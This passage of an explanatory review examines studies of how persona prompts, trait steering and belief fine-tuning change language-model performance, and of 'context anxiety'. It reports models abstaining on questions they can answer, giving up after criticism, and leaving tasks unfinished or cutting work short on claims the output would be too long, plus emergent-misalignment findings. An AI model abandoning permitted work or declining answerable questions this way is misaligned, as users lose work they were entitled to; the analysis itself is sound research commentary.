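The models met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In most of these cases the persona made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B did best. Personas written for each question didn't significantly lower its performance on any task, and the moderately specialised ones among them significantly improved it on 37% of tasks. As a very specialised expert, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

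Averaged over models and tasks, only the specialised expert personas produced a significant gain. But Gemma-2-27B wrote those personas after seeing the question, so they can contain hints. For a problem about the area of a pizza, one of the examples it was given was an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which reveals the method to use.

Some of the personas also contain instructions. One task asks models to answer from a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. The example of a specialised persona for this task is an expert in using information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". Any gain from this persona could come entirely from the instruction rather than the claim of expertise.

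Hu and colleagues concluded that expert personas hurt a model's recall of facts, which it learns earlier in training, but help with format, tone and refusing harmful requests, which it learns late. They tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with twelve personas. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics and writing, and the other four had behavioural roles such as critic and safety monitor.

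The next table gives results for the five models in the study's main comparison. MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations, which another model, Qwen3-32B, graded from 1 to 10. The two R1 models are small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, average of all 12 personas | MMLU, matching expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, matching expert |
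|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 6.78 | 6.73 |

All five models lost accuracy on MMLU when given a persona. The matching expert always scored within three points of the average persona, so most of the loss seems to come from having a persona, whatever its expertise.

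The largest losses also probably don't reflect worse recall. With the matching expert prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions, down from 77.3% and below the 25% expected from guessing. The "expert" prompt for those questions was actually a general description of a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues used the same description for MMLU's "other" category, where Llama still scored 68.0%. The low social science score therefore looks more like a problem with the answer format, such as a strong preference for one letter. Some of the overall drop may also come from losing Llama's default system prompt, because its MMLU score fell to 64.0% when the system prompt was empty.

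Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D, so even the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering. The personas therefore can't have reduced accuracy by shortening the reasoning. *Principled Personas* let the models write out their answers, which may be part of why it found less harm from expertise, though its personas were also much shorter than many of those that Hu and colleagues used.

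The benefits were less consistent than the study's conclusions suggest. Writing is one of the tasks that personas should improve, but the matching expert lowered the writing score in four of the five models. Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories. The clearest gain was in refusals. With a safety monitor persona, one model refused 70.9% of jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safety training), up from 53.2%. The persona's full text included an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so the model was largely following instructions.

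### More words without better answers

Hu and colleagues also report that expert personas consistently made answers more verbose, although they don't give lengths. They noticed this while building PRISM, a method that trains a model to use persona-like behaviour only on requests where it helps. To find those requests, they had each model grade its own answers with and without the persona.

Mistral chose the answers it gave as a mathematician in 68 of 100 comparisons, but the same persona lowered its mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10 when Qwen3-32B graded the answers. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was favoring wordy, step-by-step formatting over correct mathematics. They then switched to showing the model both answers together, twice and in opposite orders, and counted the persona as better only if it won both times. With that change, PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MT-Bench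 to 7.76 and left its MMLU score unchanged.

So an expert persona can increase elaboration while making the answers worse, and a grader that is impressed by elaboration may miss the loss.

It is hard to say what made the answers longer, because the persona texts mix claims about expertise with instructions about length and care. The mathematician in the medium-length text shows "only essential steps", and the logician in the medium-length text "would rather give a short correct answer than a long wrong one". If answers became longer despite these instructions, the tendency to elaborate as an expert must have been fairly strong, but only a token count for each persona could confirm it.

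### Names and favourite colours

The second requirement in *Principled Personas* was that irrelevant details should not matter. In their prompts, the researchers gave the models one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. For each model and task, they compared the worst result for the names, and the worst for the colours, with the result without a persona.

The difference was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points. Larger models were also affected. Llama-3.1-70B had one of the two highest rates when the prompt stated a favourite colour.

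Picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the problem. If colours had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would show a significant drop by chance on about 14% of tasks. For twelve names, the figure is about 26%. The lowest rate in the study, 14% for Qwen2.5-3B with colours, could therefore be due to chance alone. The rates near 59% are much too high to be due to chance, and names and colours also significantly lowered accuracy in a separate analysis of average effects.

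A sentence about a favourite colour implies nothing about ability. If adding such a sentence to the prompt still lowers accuracy, a drop under a novice persona isn't necessarily due to what the persona implies about skill. "Your name is Gustavo" would therefore be a better control for "You are uneducated" than no persona at all.

### Graded levels of skill

For the third requirement, the researchers used six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, three degrees of match between the persona's field and the task, and three levels of specialisation. They scored each model with Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two orderings agree. τ is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

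The largest Gemma and Llama models did significantly better with more educated personas on 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller ones and all the Qwen models usually showed no significant relationship between the persona's education and performance. Field and specialisation mattered less. On 74% to 88% of tasks, how specialised the persona was had no significant relationship with how well the model did.

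Kendall's τ takes no account of how big the differences are, and they were small. Averaged over all models and tasks, each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step in how well the field matched 0.2. Five steps separate an uneducated persona from a graduate one, so the whole range is worth about 3.5 points. (The graduate persona also did less well than its place in the order would suggest.)

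For real people, the gap would be very large, because the tasks included precalculus, physics and law, and someone without any schooling would mostly be guessing. The models clearly kept using knowledge that the character wouldn't have, so if they were imitating an uneducated person, they did so only slightly.

### Personality traits and model size

A related experiment changed the model's persona without a prompt. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that ran the verbal efficacy study) identified units inside each model that were more active in text expressing a personality trait. They then strengthened or suppressed those units while the model worked on standard benchmarks. The traits were the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

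None of these is a claim about ability, and the study measured only accuracy. Conscientiousness comes closest to effort, since psychologists associate it with persistence. The models were on average 5.8 points more accurate when steered towards high conscientiousness than towards low. But openness and extraversion had larger effects, at 11.2 and 10.4 points.

It's also unclear how much of this has to do with personality. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every change, whether it raised or lowered the trait, reduced average accuracy on the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard but improved instruction following. If both high and low extraversion make a model worse at reasoning, some of the damage probably comes from interfering with its internal activity at all. Changing randomly chosen units by the same amount would show how much.

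The researchers also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5. The effects on BIG-Bench Hard and on school mathematics problems were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. This doesn't establish that bigger models can take on a character without losing their ability to reason, because the comparison covers one model family and stops at 14 billion parameters. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose models go up to 72 billion, found no significant effect of size on how much names, colours or levels of education changed accuracy. Neither study included a leading commercial model, so we can't assume that current models respond like those tested.

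### Less effort or good acting?

The slot machine task gives the best evidence that a model can do worse in a role without doing less work. Whether it played a two-year-old or a twenty-year-old, the model got the same kind of prompt and answered with a single token, so it had no reasoning or checking to cut. The younger personas still won less, and their choices differed from the older personas' in roughly the way children's differ from adults'. Imitation explains this much better than reduced effort does.

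That conclusion doesn't necessarily extend to every novice persona, because a toddler is an extreme character and the models were from 2023. With the education personas, the models could write out their reasoning, so a less educated persona might have led them to reason less, to leave out knowledge, or both. The study didn't measure response length, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to fit either explanation.

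Two of its additional experiments come close to testing this. In one, the prompt explicitly told the model to match the persona's expected level of knowledge. If the worse answers came from role-playing, this instruction should have made the differences between education levels clearer, but it didn't do so consistently. The models may already have been imitating as much as they could, or imitation may not have been the main cause.

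In the other, the model first answered without a persona and then revised its answer in the role. This often weakened the link between education and accuracy, even in the largest models. We would expect this if a novice persona normally makes the model work less, because here the model had already done the work before taking on the role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest instead that the first answer anchored the revision. The revision prompt also reminded the model to provide the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which discouraged it from acting out a character who would get them wrong.

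Measuring the length of the reasoning would help, but it wouldn't settle the question by itself. Real novices often work longer than experts, who can see the answer at once, so a model that faithfully imitated a struggling student might write a longer reasoning trace, with more false starts, and still get the wrong answer. Shorter reasoning could also be imitation, of a character who gives up easily. A more informative test would hold the amount of reasoning fixed and check whether the model still does worse as a novice. If it does, lower effort can't be the whole explanation.

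The request is often ambiguous too. A teacher who wants practice at spotting mistakes needs a novice persona that makes them, while someone who writes "explain this as a beginner would" may only want simple words. *Principled Personas* counts lower accuracy from an uneducated persona as a success, which makes sense for the teacher. The other user would get an answer that is easier to read but also slightly more likely to be wrong, which they didn't ask for.

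## Training a model on the reactions of someone who feels incapable or capable

A prompt that calls a model incapable stays in the model's context while it works, so the model may just be responding to the words. Training removes the need for such a prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The speakers in each training set all held the same belief about themselves. The researchers then tested whether the models acted on that belief in situations unrelated to those events.

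The results are good evidence that framing a model as incapable can make it decline questions it could have answered, but much weaker evidence about its effort on the questions it does answer.

### One belief, about 340 reactions

The design comes from the cognitive model of Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist whose work led to cognitive behavioural therapy. Wills's chapter on Beck's theory describes several levels of thought. Automatic thoughts are what goes through someone's mind when something happens. Below them are rules for living, often in if/then form, and at the bottom are core beliefs such as "I am worthless". According to the theory, a single core belief shapes how a person reacts, what they notice, how they explain events, and whether they try.

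Wu and colleagues used three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their opposites (worthy, lovable and capable). Each training set contained about 340 reactions written as someone who holds one of these six beliefs. When the bus is late, a speaker who feels incapable might complain that they always get timetables wrong, while one who feels capable might look up another route. Both versions cover the same events, so the events can't explain a difference between the resulting models.

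The researchers trained the models with low-rank adapters, a cheap way of changing a model without altering its original parameters. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. An adapter leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

Only B and A change during training, and they contain far fewer numbers than W. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. Because W stays the same, researchers can attach a different adapter to the same model for each belief, or remove the adapter to get the original model back. An adapter can still change which knowledge the model uses.

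### An inventory with hidden options

To find out what the training had done, Wu and colleagues wrote a 96-item inventory with clinicians. It has twelve items for each of eight levels: core beliefs, rules, automatic thoughts, emotions, coping, attention and memory, explanations of events, and reactions to evidence against the belief. Each item consists of a situation, a question about it and six possible replies, one for each belief.

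One item from the last level is a question about what someone makes of solving a problem on their own after their team had been stuck on it for weeks.

| What the belief is about | Negative reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | "I got lucky with the angle. I couldn't repeat it." | "I broke it down properly. That's why it worked." |
| Worth | "Someone would have got there. It happened to be me." | "That was a good piece of work." |
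| Connection | "It won't change how they think of me." | "The team were pleased, which was nice." |

The replies each express a belief without stating it. This makes the item harder to satisfy than a direct statement such as "I am incapable", which a model could endorse without the belief affecting anything else.

The model never sees the six replies as a list. Instead, the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write each one after the situation and the question. The score of a reply with n tokens is

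s = (1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the reply's i-th token, given everything before it. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by length keeps a reply from scoring higher just because it is shorter. Suppose one reply has ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has six with a probability of 0.25 each. The sums are −12.0 and −8.3, so the shorter reply would score higher without the division, but the averages are −1.20 and −1.39, so the longer reply scores higher.

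This method always produces a choice, even from a model that would have dodged the question. That is useful because models trained on some of the beliefs dodge more often than models trained on others. But the chosen reply only has to be more likely than the other five, and the model might never write any of the six when answering freely.

Nine clinical raters checked whether the replies expressed the intended beliefs. They identified the correct belief out of six in about 80% of judgements, and distinguished negative beliefs from positive ones in 98%. Of their mistakes, 89% confused two beliefs with the same tone, such as worthless and unlovable. Incapable was the easiest belief to recognise, at 85%.

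After training, the models' choices moved 14 to 24 percentage points towards the trained belief on every level the training had not targeted. A model choosing at random would pick any given belief 16.7% of the time, so these are large changes for a few hundred short texts.

It is less certain how far the beliefs had to generalize beyond the training prompts. Wu and colleagues also ran a validation of the inventory on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on material with 333 prompts. They had not sorted these prompts by level, but when they matched each one to the closest level of the inventory, all eight levels were represented. In that experiment, at least, questions about attention or explanations were not entirely new to the models.

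### Incapable, or just gloomy?

A model trained on gloomy text may simply prefer gloomy replies. The inventory can detect this because every item has three negative replies, and a model that is only gloomy has no reason to prefer the one about competence. For the incapable belief, the validation measured

P(incapable | trained on incapable) − ½ [P(incapable | trained on worthless) + P(incapable | trained on unlovable)],

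where P is the share of items on which a model chose the incapable reply. The researchers did the same for the other five beliefs. The difference averaged 17.7 points and was positive for all six beliefs in all five models.

They also trained one of the five models on expressions of distress that contained no self-judgement. The next table shows how often that model chose each negative belief before any of this training, after training on distress, and after training on that belief.

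| Belief chosen | Before training | After training on distress | After training on that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 23% | 20% | 47% |
| Worthless | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| Unlovable | 13% | 15% | 27% |

Distress alone made the model more often choose replies that expressed feeling worthless, which accounts for about half of the apparent effect of training on that belief. It did not make the model more often choose replies that expressed feeling incapable, so of the effects of training on the three negative beliefs, this one is the hardest to dismiss as a side effect of mood.

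Another control used the same reactions but grouped them by things like topic or severity, or at random, instead of by belief. Models trained on these mixtures chose negative replies 73% of the time, up from 48%, but became no better at picking out one particular negative belief. So the shift towards one belief depends on the speaker's belief being consistent across the training texts.

Fine-tuning a model on any collection of short personal remarks can change how it responds, for instance by making it more likely to speak as a person with a job and friends. Comparing a belief-trained model with one trained on neutral texts, rather than with the original model, removes this general change from the measured effect of the belief training.

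### Resemblance to the training texts

The trained models might also have favoured replies that resembled their training texts. Direct copying can't explain much of the gain in the validation, since only 1.7% of the inventory's replies shared any run of five words with those texts. Paraphrase was more common, and 17 of the 96 situations closely resembled a training situation. But the models gained more on the other 79 items (18.6 points) than on those 17 (14.3 points).

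Training had a larger effect on items whose target reply was more similar to the training texts. The researchers split the items in half by this similarity. In the more similar half, their main model chose the trained belief on 20.8% of items before training and 51.4% after. In the less similar half, the share rose from 12.5% to 28.1%, a gain about half as large but still substantial.

Counting shared words misses paraphrases, so the study of ten models also controlled for semantic similarity, which is how close a reply's meaning is to that of the text the model was given. With this control, the effect of training remained, but the belief-specific effect of putting a persona description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02.

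This result is a problem for anyone who uses persona prompts to study beliefs. A description of someone who feels incapable makes incapable-sounding replies more likely, but after the similarity control, almost none of that effect was specific to the belief. The model could have produced it by matching the meaning of the description. However, a reply that follows from a belief often resembles a description of that belief, so a strict similarity control can also remove part of a real effect. This makes it more impressive that the trained effect survived the control.

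### "I don't know" to questions the model can answer

The inventory is about everyday life, whereas the main behavioural test used factual questions. Models trained on the incapable belief chose "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often than models trained on the capable belief. Wu and colleagues had predicted this before running the test, and it held in all five sets of trained models.

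Lost knowledge does not seem to explain the difference. Fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge, and a model with less knowledge should abstain more, but the researchers found no clear gap in knowledge between the two versions. On questions that both versions answered correctly, the incapable version still chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. This is possible because the test scores each reply separately, so a model can rank the right answer above the wrong ones and still rank "I don't know" above all of them.

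The ratios make the effect look larger than the differences in percentage points do. If both ranges applied to the same questions, the capable version would abstain on fewer than one question in ten, so even a moderate increase would produce a large ratio. The incapable version would still give most of the answers it knows, but a user would probably notice losing an extra one in ten.

This result is worrying because it covers only questions that both versions could answer. Declining a question is better than getting it wrong, but on these questions the extra abstention has no such benefit.

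The comparison is also between two trained models, so the gap alone doesn't show which model's behavior changed. Training on incapable reactions may have made one more hesitant, or training on capable reactions may have made the other bolder. This matters to a company that wants its assistant to sound modest, because only the first would mean that training on modest texts makes the assistant answer less often.

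A habit of speech could also explain part of the effect. People who feel incapable often say they don't know what to do, so a model trained to talk like them may become more likely to reply "I don't know" to anything. This habit would less easily explain an increase in other ways of declining, such as asking to skip the question.

### Giving up, and how general it was

The incapable models also stopped more often after being told that they were wrong. Stopping is the study's closest measure of persistence, but it is linked less strongly to the competence belief than abstention is. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on worthless instead of worthy reactions changed stopping nearly as much as training on incapable instead of capable ones. A model that speaks as someone worthless may therefore give up after criticism without any particular view of its ability.

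Two other outcomes, giving up on hard problems and stated confidence, turned out to depend on negativity in general, though they look like obvious signs of low self-efficacy. A model trained to react as an unlovable person, with no mention of competence, could therefore also say it was less sure of its answers. If a model's stated confidence drops after fine-tuning, a developer can't conclude from this alone that the training taught it something about its ability, because the new texts might just have been sadder.

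The effects of success and failure weren't symmetrical either. In the validation, models trained on positive beliefs usually used the belief to explain good events, but were 31.1 points less likely to do so for bad ones. Models trained on negative beliefs showed little difference between the two. Someone training a model to be confident might find that the confidence disappears when something goes wrong, which is when persistence matters most. Wu and colleagues didn't design the inventory to test this, and treat it only as an observation.

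### A prompt often does the same

Prompting reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 cases, all except the competence tasks in Qwen3-8B. So most of the changes in behaviour don't require training, even though the belief-specific effect of a persona prompt on the inventory almost disappeared under the similarity control.

That combination has at least two possible explanations. A prompt may give the model something like a belief, and the similarity control may be strict enough to hide it. Or the behaviours may not need a belief, and a model may say "I don't know" more often whenever it is speaking as someone who would. The second explanation is simpler, and it would also apply to at least some of the trained models' behaviour. But a user who read a trained model's whole prompt still couldn't see why it was declining.

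The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. In the validation, detailed persona prompts raised the five small models' choice of the intended belief by only 1.4 points, compared with 17.8 for training. The researchers had first trained these models to speak in the first person, which seems to have made them less responsive to prompts. Without that step, the prompts raised the choice of the intended belief by 5.3 points, still far less than training did. Four larger models available to the researchers only through an API, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, responded much more strongly to prompts. When the prompt included a one-sentence statement of a negative belief, these models expressed that belief in about half of their free-form replies.

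That sentence also did better than six published methods for simulating therapy patients, which reached 36% to 45% using prompts that describe the patient in much more detail. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sentence's wording was close to the inventory's own, but it suggests that a long description can weaken the belief it is meant to convey.

### Belief or character?

The title of Wu and colleagues' paper refers to instilling beliefs, but they say their inventory measures only whether a belief organises a model's replies, not whether the model holds it in any deeper sense. The evidence that they instilled beliefs in this narrower sense is strong. It leaves open whether the model has changed its estimate of its own ability or has learned to speak as a character who has a low opinion of their own ability.

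Research on emergent misalignment makes the character explanation more plausible. This research found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this broad effect largely disappears when the insecure code is presented as material for a security course. The code barely changes, but it no longer implies that the writer means harm. Wu and colleagues' comparison similarly keeps the events the same and changes only what the text implies about the speaker.

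That study also looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers that researchers can add or remove while the model runs. The study identified a small set of directions that were already present before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout the training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no such training raised it to as much as 45.4%. Wu and colleagues found a parallel result for beliefs about the self in their own experiments with activation directions.

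If adding a direction to an untrained model is enough to produce these effects, the model probably already had the disposition available, and training made it the default. That would help explain why about 340 short reactions can have such broad effects. But the direction might not represent competence alone, because a direction found by contrasting capable with incapable text can also capture differences in tone and vocabulary.

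The form of the training texts may also matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs based on the same content did. The reactions in Wu and colleagues' validation were also replies to questions, so novels or diaries by people who doubt themselves may not have the same effect on a model trained on them.

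### Effort and length

All the behavioural tasks scored candidate replies, so the models wrote no reasoning trace or answer whose length could be measured. They could not work longer, check a result or leave out a step. Stopping after an error was also measured as a preference between replies, and carrying on required no extra work from the model. A reasoning model that began to doubt itself might still work through the question, find the answer and give it.

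The validation did include free writing, with a limit of 96 tokens per reply. Three small language models judged which belief each reply expressed. By their judgments, the trained models expressed the intended belief 61.6% of the time, against 22.6% for models given a detailed persona prompt. The judges agreed with the intended belief on only 57% of replies where it was known, but the 39-point gap is too large for their errors to explain. It shows that the trained beliefs appear in the model's own writing. The comparison did not measure whether a speaker who feels incapable writes less.

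Reply length complicated one part of the validation, which used Eeyore, a model that other researchers had trained to simulate people with depression. Its developers wanted short replies, and its median reply was six words, compared with 68 for the model it was based on. In its free text, Eeyore appeared to express the assigned belief 10 to 20 points less often than the original model, but many of its replies were too short to classify, and counting them differently could have erased the gap. When the researchers scored fixed replies instead, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. An experiment on effort would face the same problem if the training texts showing the reactions of someone who feels incapable were shorter than those for someone who feels capable.

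## When a model's own low estimate makes it stop early

A model can give up on a task even when no one has told it that it is incapable. For example, a reasoning model asked for a very long list of moves may write in its trace that the full list would be too long to write, then stop after a few dozen moves. The remark works like a prompt telling the model it is incapable, except that the model wrote it itself, though the remark may also be true.

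Some models have quite often stopped early when their own estimates were low. It is much less certain that the low estimates caused them to stop, and some stops that researchers attributed to self-doubt look like correct judgements.

### Where the term "context anxiety" comes from

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported an early version of the pattern in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that get harder in regular steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 12 need 4,095. The models' reasoning traces became longer as the puzzles got harder, until accuracy was close to collapsing. The traces then became shorter, although the models were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

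Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a limit in their reasoning. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely written by Claude Opus, and pointed out that models sometimes give a different reason for stopping. In one transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, so they evidently knew the method. But there were too few trials for a firm result, and writing a well-known program is a different task from listing 32,767 moves.

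The term "context anxiety" appeared in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), an engineering post by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to estimate that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. The word "anxiety" describes this behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

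### How often it happens

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic attempt to measure context anxiety, which they define as worrying about finishing within the token limit despite having enough tokens. They tested six reasoning models from 2025 on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 8, 10 and 12 disks, using 30 problems of each size, and collected 1,585 usable attempts.

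The researchers identified context anxiety by having another language model read each reasoning trace and count statements that the final answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out. They called a failure anxiety-driven if the tested model gave up with such a claim, and capability-driven if it tried and got the solution wrong. The last column of the next table is calculated from the study's figures of about 25 tokens per move for the Claude models and 13 for the others.

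| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks | Output limit in tokens | Tokens needed to list the moves for 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
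| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

The models vary widely in how often they give up this way, and the variation doesn't follow accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never did so and had the worst scores, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so most often and did better than three of the others at 8 disks.

The last two columns are a problem for the study because Igbinedion and colleagues say that every puzzle fits within the models' limits, but by their own figures the 12-disk answer is far too long for both Claude models. They also report that Sonnet 3.7 refused nearly all of the hardest problems. The accuracy figures imply that Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86 problems, of which about 63 would be anxiety-driven. If it refused all 30 of the 12-disk problems, nearly half of those 63 refusals were correct. The 12-disk answer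 does fit within the limits of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but it would leave fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning if the answer and reasoning share the limit.

This calculation relies on numbers that are not all consistent. The study's appendix gives Sonnet 4.5 an accuracy of 2% at 12 disks, which would be impossible if the answer needed 102,000 tokens. The 2% is also odd because a single success in 30 attempts would be 3.3%.

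The detector is not very reliable either. Three people labelled 50 of the traces, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement between a panel of six model judges and the human consensus was 0.42. The panel flagged 21% of the traces that the people considered free of context anxiety and missed 20% of those they thought showed it. With errors of that size, the smallest percentages in the table may not mean much. The detector also counts it when a model calls a list of 4,095 moves "impractical" to write out. That isn't necessarily an expression of doubt, because the model may be declining a tedious task that it believes it could do.

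### What the token estimates measure

Igbinedion and colleagues suspected that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. To test this, they calculated

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens,

where a value above 1 means that the model guessed too high. T was about 1.24 for attempts with context anxiety and 0.81 for the others. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that would mean estimates of 1,240 and 810. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a model expects a task to need too many tokens, stops before making a real attempt, and therefore fails.

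But the model made these estimates after it had finished. The prompt showed it the solution it had written and asked it to count the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. So T measures how well a model can judge the length of a text it has been shown, not how well it can forecast how long a task will take.

The order matters because stopping early could produce the overestimate. Suppose models, like people guessing quantities, tend to guess too high for small numbers and too low for large ones. They would then overestimate the length of an abandoned answer, which is short, and underestimate the length of a complete list of a thousand moves. The same difference in T would then appear even if no model had ever stopped because of an estimate.

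Forecasts can also be wrong in the other direction. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents underestimated their token use when asked to predict it before starting. A model with that bias would probably start too many long tasks. This is consistent with models' forecasts in general, which are more often overconfident than underconfident. But coding and disk puzzles are too different for one result to refute the other.

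### Does the estimate cause the stopping?

The study's main evidence of harm is a regression, a statistical model that here predicts accuracy from whether the trace showed context anxiety:

Y = α + βC + μ + γ + ε.

Y is accuracy on an attempt, C is the detector's score for context anxiety, μ adjusts for the model, γ adjusts for the number of disks, α is a constant, and ε is the remaining error. The estimate of β is −0.153, so attempts with context anxiety were about 15 percentage points less accurate than expected for the model and puzzle size.

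The adjustments only partly account for difficulty, because they use a single gap between two models for all puzzle sizes, and the real gap varies with size. o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 both solve every 2-disk puzzle, but at 8 disks o4-mini scores 61% and DeepSeek R1 scores 29%. The gap averages 10 points over all sizes, so adjusting for the model removes only about a third of the 32-point gap at 8 disks. If DeepSeek's worried remarks are concentrated on the large puzzles, the regression will wrongly attribute some of the remaining gap to those remarks.

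The regression is also somewhat circular, because a model that abandons a puzzle can't get it right. Accuracy would be lower whether the worry caused the model to stop or was just how it explained stopping. The regression also doesn't include the token estimates, so it can't show that overestimating leads to failure.

The length of the traces doesn't fit the prophecy very well either. Failed attempts with context anxiety used more tokens than failed attempts without it, but a model that gave up before really trying should use fewer. Perhaps these models worked on the puzzle for a long time, got stuck, and only then mentioned the length.

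Correct answers with context anxiety were also about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer than those without it, which Igbinedion and colleagues take as a sign that worry makes models inefficient. But a longer trace has more room for a worried remark, so the extra length could be why the remarks appear. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, correct answers with context anxiety were shorter, so the two tasks differ on length even though the researchers describe them as showing the same pattern.

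A better test would change the model's estimate without changing the task or the real limit. Cognition came close to running this test by accident. It switched on a version of Sonnet 4.5 with a context window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally and stopped cutting its work short. The usable space had not grown, so the model had probably been taking shortcuts because it believed it was running out. This is the best evidence for a causal effect, but Cognition gives no figures, and the long-window version may have differed in other ways.

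Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that a simple linear formula can read a rough estimate of output length from the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Strengthening this signal in Llama-3.1-8B made its answers to school mathematics problems longer, and weakening it made them shorter. So a model may well have an internal estimate that affects when it stops. However, this is an estimate of length, and it can be low without the model having a low estimate of its ability to write a long answer.

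The behaviour also depends on the model. Summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, so Anthropic's engineers had to restart it with an empty context window and a set of notes. With Claude Opus 4.5, the problem had gone and the restarts had become "dead weight", according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. Results from 2025 models may therefore not apply to the models people use now.

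### Making the model continue

The most direct way to find out whether models that stopped early could have succeeded is to make them carry on, which Igbinedion and colleagues did not do. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still ran into trouble at around 8 disks, and it used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles became too hard for it. Since each request called for only a short answer, the length of the answer required can hardly explain that drop.

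In another version, two copies of the model took turns. They kept using many tokens on puzzles they couldn't solve, and the added persistence didn't help. They often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

Igbinedion and colleagues instead tried to remove the behaviour through training. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that reached a correct solution and showed no sign of context anxiety. They also trained a control version on correct traces that were not filtered for context anxiety. For the test on new puzzle sizes, the training data included only puzzles with even numbers of disks.

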